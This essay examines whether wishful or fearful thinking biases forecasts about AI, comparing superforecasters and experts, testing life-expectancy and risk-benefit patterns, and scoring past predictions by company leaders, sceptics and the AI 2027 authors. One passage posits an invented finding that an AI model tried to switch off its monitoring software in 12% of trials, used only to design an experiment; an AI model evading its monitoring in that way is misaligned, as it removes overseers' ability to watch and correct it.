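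Estimates of other dangers are a better test of whether a stake in AI caused the gap between experts and superforecasters. Nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.07%, a ratio nearly as large as the one for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, yet a researcher whose career depends on AI gains nothing by exaggerating the danger of nuclear war. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, which would raise or lower all their estimates together.

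This is evidence against a motive specific to AI, but weaker evidence against a motive that applies to every catastrophic risk. Some participants work on existential risk in general and would gain if people worried more about any part of it.

### Why the superforecasters might be too calm

The matching charge against superforecasters is that they are defending a habit of expecting little change. McCluskey wrote that many of them suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought this was understandable for anyone who had seen 75 years of headlines in which AI was always about 30 years away.

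The rival explanation is that the two groups chose different base rates, or frequencies of similar past events. They agreed where the history is clear, with both putting the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100. This agreement also makes it unlikely that experts are simply bad at using small numbers, although the wording of the question may matter. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million.

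AI has no such history, so people have to decide what it resembles. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither choice is obviously unreasonable, and a person could make either without wanting a particular answer. But a wish could also easily influence the choice, because no data will show that it was wrong.

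Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. If superforecasters gave low estimates because they refused to imagine big changes in technology, asking them to assume such a change should remove most of the gap. A survey after the tournament roughly tested this. Among respondents, the median superforecaster had put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and the median AI expert had put it at 2%. When respondents were asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six.

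Superforecasters also treated the subject as important. In the survey, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 to be divided among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Several sceptics in the later collaboration called a 1% risk, or even their own lower estimates, alarmingly high. People defending a belief that nothing much will happen would have had little reason to volunteer this concern.

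Astral Codex Ten suggests that estimates may also be low because nobody gets paid or congratulated for predicting extinction correctly. But that was true of both groups, so it can explain the gap between them only if superforecasters care much more about their scores than the experts do.

### When they expect general AI

LEAP's eighth survey, held in April and May 2026, asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 2050.

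That date is for a system that is on sale and that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The date is also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, so someone who gave that only a 30% chance could still have answered 2050.

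In XPT, AI experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters expected one by 2060. Experts in LEAP forecast 2050, but this later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because the two studies used different definitions and not all of LEAP's experts specialize in AI.

Superforecasters seem willing to change their minds about AI's power. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same LEAP question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

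Superforecasters revised their answers more than the experts did, which would be less likely if they were defending a habit of predicting no change. If the chance of such a revision is 0.3 for people defending the habit and 0.5 for others (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio is 0.6, which lowers a 50% probability of motivated reasoning to about 38%. This evidence is limited because rapid progress since 2022 has made it embarrassing to expect little from AI. No event has yet put the same pressure on low estimates of extinction risk in 2100, and people can expect powerful AI without expecting disaster.

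### Forecasting their own replacement

Superforecasters had an obvious stake in one question. LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat the score that superforecasters achieved in 2024 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. It described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting.

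Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that description, though not to the dates, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It said the institute's blog post had left out a passage from the full report in which forecasters questioned what the milestone would mean. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI benefits from access to more information. AI systems now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent expected one of them to pass by luck eventually.

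If the institute's summary is right, the result is evidence against bias from self-interest. Superforecasters would lose income and status if machines replaced them, so self-interest should have led them to give the latest date, but they gave the earliest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of their giving the earliest date is 0.2 if self-interest biases them and 0.4 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, which would lower a 50% prior probability of bias to 33%.

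On Good Judgment's reading, the early date threatened superforecasters' pride much less, because they could predict that AI would soon pass the test and still say that the test doesn't measure what they do. If self-interested superforecasters were almost as likely to give that answer as unbiased ones, say with probability 0.35 rather than 0.4, the probability of bias falls only to 47%. But superforecasters may also have named an early date because they understood the benchmark's weaknesses better than the other groups did, in which case the date would reflect better information rather than self-interest.

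Good Judgment has the clearest stake in the dispute, since its customers pay for human judgment. The institute has a smaller stake, because a milestone on its own benchmark attracts more attention if people think it matters. Neither stake makes the objections wrong, and some are easy to check. For example, if a system slightly too weak to pass has a 2% chance of passing each test by luck, and the institute runs 26 independent tests in a year, the chance of at least one lucky pass is about 41%.

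The institute could avoid most of these objections by asking each group when AI will beat a new team of superforecasters in a direct contest, with both sides answering the same questions at the same time. If superforecasters gave a much later date than the experts for this contest, after giving an earlier one for ForecastBench, their ForecastBench answer would be weaker evidence that they are indifferent to being replaced.

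## Testing for wishful or fearful thinking within a person's answers

When we compare groups such as superforecasters and AI experts, we have to guess who joined each group and what its members already knew. Some tests need less guesswork, and no information about anyone's employer or wealth, because they look for patterns in people's answers that wishful thinking would produce but the evidence wouldn't justify. For example, the evidence about when AI will match human abilities doesn't depend on the forecaster's age. If older forecasters consistently expect this to happen sooner, something besides that evidence is probably affecting their answers.

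### Dating AI within one's own lifetime

The Maes–Garreau law says that people tend to predict that technologies they look forward to will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Some of Maes's colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped to live forever by uploading their minds to computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every forecaster.

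Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how closely the dates matched. Kelly collected his own set of predictions of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans and the future becomes impossible to imagine. Half the forecasters expected it before they died, assuming that they would live to 100. This only weakly supports the law, because a 40-year-old who lives to 100 has 60 years left, and many people would choose a date within 60 years even if they had no particular wish to see the singularity. Kelly also suggested that people place the events they imagine before their own death because they find it hard to imagine the world after it, which would explain the pattern without any wish.

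Comparing forecasters of different ages is a stricter test. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive just before they died, a 30-year-old would predict it in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. The correlation between age and predicted delay would be close to −1. Fear could produce a similar correlation, because someone who wants AI to arrive only after their death needs a shorter delay at 60 than at 30.

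AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how far off they predicted human-level AI to be, using a database of predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Older people expected it very slightly sooner, but age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used an earlier version of the database to test whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lifespan. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the 95 dated predictions. Of those 55, 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. An earlier post by Armstrong, *AI timeline predictions*, gave 6 out of 37 (16%). Both figures are close to what we might expect by chance. If predictions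 were spread evenly from 30 years before the forecaster's expected death to 30 years after it, about 17% would fall within five years of it.

These results are evidence against a strong effect but not against a weak one. With 55 forecasters, an observed correlation of −0.017 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.28 and 0.25. The dates are also rough, because Armstrong replaced ranges with their midpoints and had to interpret phrases such as "during this century". Such errors make a real correlation harder to detect.

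The law may still hold for technologies that would save the forecaster's life. AI Impacts points out that the supposed motive is the wish to avoid death, which uploading would satisfy directly and human-level AI would not. Maes's colleagues thought superhuman AI would quickly invent uploading, so they had a personal reason to want such AI soon, but many people in the database may have had no such hope. A better test would be to ask forecasters whether they expect AI to greatly extend their lives, and calculate the correlation separately for those who do.

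The test would also need to question a sample of people rather than collect public predictions. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that people are more likely to talk publicly about the arrival of AI if they think it is near. This selection effect could explain why so many published dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that forecasters always predict AI in about 20 years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Forecasters who choose a date in that range make their work seem important but won't be proved wrong during their careers. The clustering could also reflect a liking for round numbers.

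They also concluded, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column recording each prediction's method, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. That label meant the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion, so an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Brooks and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which doesn't affect the life-expectancy test because that test didn't divide forecasters by expertise.

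Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Each group made few predictions. The gap could come from motive, selection or expertise, as could the earlier finding that AGI researchers expect AGI sooner.

### Judging risk and benefit together

Wishful thinking can also affect how a person's judgments of risk and benefit relate to each other. Useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but a technology that is both useless and dangerous rarely lasts. We would therefore expect risk and benefit to be unrelated or to rise together across real technologies. But people tend to think a technology is safer the more useful they find it.

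Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was related to how a person generally felt about the technology. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000), Finucane and colleagues found that the link grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, they gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, and this changed people's ratings of both. They proposed that people use an affect heuristic, basing both judgments on one overall feeling about the technology.

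In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a text about each, and rated them again. Texts that emphasised high risks lowered the benefit ratings by about 1 point, and texts that described the risks as low raised them by 0.7. Texts about large benefits lowered the risk ratings by 0.6, but texts about small benefits did not raise them. Participants read, for example, that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or running motors, which is no reason to think gas is dangerous.

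These results show that people's judgments of benefit can change when they learn only about risk, but not that a wish causes the change, since someone can dislike nuclear power without wanting it to be useless. Efendic and colleagues also note that the experiment did not test whether feelings caused the effect, and that some participants may have understood "risky" as "bad".

An inverse link between estimates of risk and benefit is reasonable when the same fact raises one and lowers the other. An AI system that makes frequent mistakes is less useful and more dangerous, so learning about them should raise a person's estimate of the risk and lower their estimate of the benefit. Learning that AI is more capable than they thought should often raise both, since a system that can design medicines might also help someone design poisons. If people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become,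 those who expect the most capable AI should give high estimates of both risk and benefit. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases but sees no danger in it needs a further reason, such as a belief that AI will be easy to control. A further reason is also needed to expect extinction but hardly any benefits, perhaps a belief that the catastrophe will come first.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Finucane's experiment with AI, but a German survey has measured how ratings of AI's risks and benefits correlate. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". People who gave higher risk ratings on average tended to give lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of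 −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. The weaker correlation among experts may mean that they rely less on a general feeling about AI. However, each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios, so some of the correlation may come from which scenarios each person got.

AI Impacts also suggested checking whether people who think AI will be good tend to think it will come soon. In the survey, experts who considered the scenarios more likely within ten years also rated them more positively, with a correlation of 0.39. Among the public, the correlation was only 0.04. Wishful thinking would produce the experts' pattern, but so would a belief that AI is becoming more reliable, since reliable AI would be both more widely used and more beneficial.

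To repeat Finucane's experiment with AI, researchers would need information that bears only on risk or only on benefit. They could show people evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery, then ask for the probability that humans will lose control of AI by 2050. If these people gave lower estimates than a comparison group, that would suggest wishful thinking, or at least that a general feeling about AI influenced their answers. To look for fearful thinking, researchers could show other people evidence about loss of control and ask how many new drugs AI will help discover. Some participants might have sensible reasons for connecting the two, so researchers should also ask everyone to explain their answers.

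### Reading a table with an unwelcome answer

People often examine evidence more closely when they dislike it, but this is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because Bayesian reasoning can justify extra scrutiny of evidence that conflicts with prior beliefs. Mistakes in arithmetic are easier to judge, since a sum has only one right answer whatever the reader believes.

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this on two samples of German adults (1,692 and 2,464 people). They first measured attitudes to AI, then showed people tables of invented results and asked which of two methods did better. One table showed how many residents were satisfied with the handling of their parking permit applications.

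| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks have a larger number of satisfied residents, but AI has the higher satisfaction rate, at 83% compared with 78%. Other participants saw the same numbers with the rows labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", so their opinion of AI couldn't affect how they read the numbers. Hemesath and Tepe also swapped the numbers for some participants, so that the clerks had the higher rate.

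Participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer than people who saw the neutral labels when it strongly agreed with their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly conflicted. The effect was similar for a table comparing the safety of self-driving and ordinary cars. For forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend, an unwelcome answer made people less accurate, but a welcome one made no clear difference.

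Participants' views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly mattered much less, except in the prison example, where an answer that conflicted with those views lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

The neutral labels show that the errors weren't just due to poor arithmetic, but they don't rule out an effect of prior belief. Only 52% of answers about parking permits were correct, barely better than chance. Someone who can't work out the table has to guess, and can reasonably choose the method they already thought was better. The attitude scale can't isolate the effect of prior belief because it combines beliefs, such as expecting AI to make errors, with feelings, such as finding it sinister. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that people may also give less weight to data if they distrust the source. Paying participants to calculate the two percentages before they choose would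 help. If someone calculated 83% and 78% correctly and still chose the clerks, that choice would be much harder to defend as reasonable.

### Presenting a finding as a fact or a hypothesis

To show that someone gave a finding too little weight, an investigator must know how much weight it deserves, but few findings about AI risk have a single correct weight that people can calculate. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, avoid this problem by asking people how much a finding would change their minds.

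The researchers recruited 2,000 Americans and asked each about five of nine political issues. On climate change, for instance, participants guessed how many of the past 20 years were the hottest on record according to NASA. The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups. A control group stated its opinions, such as how strongly it agreed that climate change was happening. A second group learned that NASA's answer was 19 before stating its opinions. A third group said what it would think if the answer were 19, without learning that it was, and did the same for two other figures.

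The third group said that the facts would change its opinions noticeably. But the opinions of the people who learned the facts were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap between the predicted and actual changes came mainly from facts that didn't suit people's politics. People who think a fact is irrelevant can say so when they consider it hypothetically, so the test doesn't count them as biased for ignoring it.

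The gap may partly reflect what people say about hypothetical facts rather than how they respond to real ones. Lilley and Wheaton suggest that people like to see themselves as open-minded, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how much an unwelcome fact would change their views. Considering three different figures in a row may also have encouraged participants to vary their answers.

At the end of the survey, the researchers told the third group the true figures and asked for their actual opinions. People mostly did what they had said they would on questions they had already answered hypothetically, but on closely related new questions they resisted unwelcome facts almost as much as everyone else. Committing in advance seems to have helped, though perhaps only because people wanted to appear consistent. The benefit had weakened a week later.

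### Trying this on a finding about AI risk

To use this design on both optimists and pessimists about AI, researchers would need one alarming finding and one reassuring one. Suppose that an independent evaluator has found that a new AI model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 12% of trials. In a separate test, the company's safeguards blocked 99% of attempts to misuse the model. (These findings and all the numbers below are invented.)

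A few weeks before the experiment, the researchers ask participants to estimate the probability that, by 2040, AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. They also ask which kind of finding each person would rather read. Lilley and Wheaton could use people's politics to infer which facts were unwelcome, but it is harder to infer this from people's views on AI. A pessimist might dislike reassuring news because it threatens their reputation, or welcome it because they want to live. The example below includes only optimists who would rather read the reassuring finding and pessimists who would rather read the alarming one.

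On the day, everyone first guesses the evaluator's figure, because a pessimist who expected 40% would find 12% reassuring. The researchers then randomly assign people to receive no finding, consider one as a hypothesis or learn one as a fact. They name the evaluator with both the hypothesis and the fact, so that distrust of the source affects both equally. Finally, they ask everyone again for the probability of a disaster. The table gives possible average answers from people whose guesses were lower than the alarming figure or higher than the reassuring one.

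| Group | Finding | No finding | As a hypothesis | As a fact | Share of the predicted change that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Alarming | 5% | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Optimists | Reassuring | 5% | 3% | 3.4% | 80% |
| Pessimists | Alarming | 40% | 50% | 48% | 80% |
| Pessimists | Reassuring | 40% | 30% | 36% | 40% |

In this example, optimists say the alarming finding would raise their estimate by 5 points, but their estimate rises by only 1. Pessimists say the reassuring finding would lower their estimate by 10 points, but it falls by only 4. People also change their minds a little less than they predicted when they like the finding, so part of the gap is probably a general tendency to overestimate how much they will change their minds. The larger shortfall for findings they dislike is the evidence of motivated reasoning. Both groups show it, the optimists more strongly.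 If the pessimists had made 80% of the predicted change after both findings, only the optimists would have shown signs of bias.

If pessimists' answers varied as much as the extinction estimates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the experiment would need about 230 people in each group to reliably detect the difference between 30% and 36%. To show that the shortfall was larger for the reassuring finding than for the alarming one, it would need about 1,040 people in each of four groups. Adjusting for the estimates people gave a few weeks earlier would reduce that number to about 370 per group if their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8.

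The findings also have to be new to the participants. Company staff who had already seen the test results would have taken them into account, so seeing them again would not change their answers, and the staff would look more stubborn than they were. The researchers could arrange with the evaluator to run the experiment just before the results are published, and exclude anyone who has already seen them.

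Anyone can try a simpler version alone by writing down, before opening a safety report, how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk. Lilley and Wheaton's results suggest doing this for every question that matters, because someone who does it only for the risk estimate may still find a way to avoid changing their mind about whether the company should release the model.

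## Scoring past forecasts for errors in the direction of interest

Chief executives and famous critics seldom volunteer for experiments, but they have made many public forecasts about AI, and some are now old enough to check.

Anyone who forecasts something uncertain will sometimes be wrong, so being wrong does not by itself indicate motivated reasoning. But an unbiased forecaster should miss about equally often in both directions, while a biased one should miss more often in the direction of their stake. Suppose that 70% of a biased person's errors suit their stake, compared with 50% of an unbiased person's (these numbers are invented). A single error that suits the stake then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises a 50% probability of bias to 58%. If eight out of ten errors suit it, the ratio is about 5.3 and the probability rises from 50% to 84%.

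### From old statements to signed errors

The investigator first needs a list of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out. One way is to go through every interview a person gave in a given year and write down each claim that has a date and a checkable outcome, before looking up what happened. Someone who starts from the forecasts they remember will mostly list spectacular failures and successes.

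The investigator then writes rules for deciding whether each claim came true, including what to do if the evidence disappears. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so the question had no answer.

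The rules can even reverse the direction of an error. On the forecasting site Metaculus, elifland (2022) asked in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* how well AI would do by 2025 on the harder part of QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The community predicted 80.6, and the recorded result was 69.7. XPT's organisers found the opposite error: AI did better on QuALITY than participants expected. An investigator who chose between these questions afterwards could make forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic about the same test.

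The next step is to calculate each forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Brier scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Easier questions could explain the second, better score.

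Squaring an error hides its direction, so the investigator also needs the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. In this invented example, two employees predict whether their company will meet each of four targets.

| Did the company meet the target? | Employee A | Signed error | Employee B | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | −20 points | 80% | −20 points |
| No | 80% | +80 points | 80% | +80 points |
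| Yes | 80% | −20 points | 20% | −80 points |
| No | 80% | +80 points | 20% | +20 points |
| **Average** | Brier score 0.34 | +30 points | Brier score 0.34 | 0 points |

The two are equally inaccurate, but only A's errors lean toward the company. The average matters because the signed error on a single yes-or-no question reveals very little. Any forecast between 0% and 100% is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't.

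Finally, the investigator checks what a simple rule would have predicted, such as no change or a continuation of the recent trend. If the rule misses in the same direction by a similar amount, the forecaster may simply have been surprised like everyone else. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024 gives only $19.2 billion. Extrapolation would have produced most of the same error, which leaves little to attribute to a motive.

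### The first results from XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
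| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' errors fit the prediction, based on the record of stakes, that they would slightly underestimate the pace of change. The experts' errors fit their stake less well. Rapid progress makes AI risk a more important subject, so experts with careers in it should have overestimated progress if their stake was biasing them.

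The charge that superforecasters always assume little will change does not fit their forecasts about climate technology, which overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Still, the experts expected even more change ($3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes), so superforecasters were the more cautious group about climate technology, as they were about AI. Their caution made them more accurate than the experts about climate technology but less accurate about AI.

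The two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between XPT's most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

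Accuracy was also unrelated to people's views on long-range risk, with correlations close to zero. These results therefore don't justify dismissing either people who worry about AI or superforecasters as bad forecasters. But few of the questions were about AI, and all of them were short-range.

### How much one surprise matters

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. XPT participants had forecast the year this would happen, but we can treat their task as a yes-or-no question about whether it would happen by July 2025.

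*Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835*

*Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955*

If AI had failed, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005. Superforecasters stood to gain about 0.007 by giving the lower probability if AI failed, and to lose about 0.119 if it succeeded. They would need to be right on about 17 similar questions to make up for being wrong on one.

One surprise can therefore noticeably change a forecaster's average score. If a superforecaster's other 37 answers had an average score of 0.10 (an invented figure), the Olympiad result would raise the average across all 38 from 0.097 to 0.122. A ranking of forecasters who have each answered a few dozen questions may depend on one or two events.

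Like repeated surveys of the same companies, the four AI results are not independent, because the same advances in language models probably contributed to all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster who is biased against AI has a 0.8 chance of underestimating each result and an unbiased one has a 0.5 chance. If the results were independent, four underestimates would have a likelihood ratio of 6.6 and raise a 50% probability of bias to 87%. If a single cause produced all four, the ratio would be 1.6 and the probability would rise only to 62%.

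Earlier contests add some evidence of a lasting tendency to underestimate AI progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked superforecasters in 2021 to predict progress on MATH and MMLU, and they underestimated it. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his contest for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more. Two of these tests were also in XPT, so the errors in the contests and in XPT partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

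### Company leaders

Tournament participants underestimated AI progress, but the best-known forecasts by company leaders have overestimated it. In a March 2025 interview, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it.

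An investigator should work from a forecast's original wording rather than from news reports. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" in its article but left it out of a photo caption, so the caption presented a possibility as a firm prediction.

Amodei's six-month deadline for AI to be writing 90% of code passed in September 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and said that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. A different scoring rule might give a different verdict, because Amodei did not specify whether he meant code at Anthropic, at software companies or everywhere. He also gave no probability. If "I think" meant 80%, a false result gives a Brier score of 0.64 and a signed error of +80 points, in the direction of his stake. In his twelve-month claim, "may" could mean 30% to 60%, so if that claim was also false, its Brier score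 would be between 0.09 and 0.36.

He made two other useful forecasts in the interview. He was 70 or 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work that people do on a computer. Taken as 75%, that forecast will score 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. He also said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year, meaning they could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic did move to that level. He was warning about his own products, so this counts slightly against the charge that he plays down their dangers, though Anthropic itself decides which level applies.

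Altman and Musk also have one settled forecast each on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions. It records both as misses. Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In 2025 Musk moved the date, saying superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Altman has said AGI will probably be developed during the current president's term, which runs until January 2029.

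All three forecasts that proved wrong erred in the direction of the men's financial interests, since investors will pay more for a company whose technology is about to transform the economy. But with the invented numbers used earlier, one such error raises the probability of bias for each man only from 50% to 58%. Counting all three errors together would be unfair if the graders chose these forecasts because they were memorable.

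The case is weakened further because people with smaller stakes made similar errors. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Taylor graded were too optimistic about what AI would be able to do, including some by pseudonymous posters with no known stake in an AI company. One predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test on which the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Another thought that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs after six more months. Enthusiasm about AI could explain both these errors and the leaders'.

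Taylor acknowledges a selection effect, as there is with published dates for human-level AI. AI Forecast Ledger likewise selects the "loudest" forecasts. Five of its 11 forecasts are settled and only one of those came true, but that doesn't mean people in general are right about AI a fifth of the time. The successful forecast was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

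Even a long record of errors wouldn't show whether a leader believed his own forecasts. Checking whether his forecasts become bolder when his company is raising money requires a different test.

### Sceptics

If sceptics' stakes bias them, they should make the opposite error and expect too little progress. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the "Marcus-Brundage tasks", a set of challenges named after him and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judged him correct because AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the tasks. A correct forecast has no error to count for or against him. It also doesn't demonstrate much skill if AI could do almost none of the tasks when he wrote, because predicting no change would then have been correct too.

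The statistician Nate Silver seems to have erred in the direction of his interest when he forecast how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that he expected it to take 10 to 15 years. The economist Tyler Cowen said one or two years. Silver is famous for his forecasts, so he benefits if human forecasters remain hard to replace.

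Less than two years later, Cowen looks closer to right. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggesting that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals on Metaculus beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system, so whether Cowen was right depends on what counts as matching the best forecasters.

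But the trend at the time supported Silver. The professionals' lead had grown from 8.9 points in late 2024 to 17.7 in early 2025 and 20.0 the next quarter. Anyone who extrapolated those results would have been too pessimistic about AI as well, so there is much less need to explain Silver's error by a motive.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), another forecaster openly revises a claim made a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks AI is close. The revision goes against the writer's interest as a human forecaster, but the writer also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has a stake in the new opinion too.

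Some sceptical forecasts will be hard to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will not be meaningfully improving itself. Publishing these predictions in advance deserves credit, but a sceptic and a safety researcher could look at the same events and disagree about whether they were scary.

### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

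*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. Its authors run the AI Futures Project, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Their stake would lead them to overestimate the speed of progress, because slower progress makes the danger less urgent.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events expected to take two years would take just over three. The project had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted,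 but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion.

Most of the forecasters' errors are in the direction of their stake. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that when they repeated the exercise in August 2026, events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as they had predicted. They had still overestimated the pace, but by less than before.

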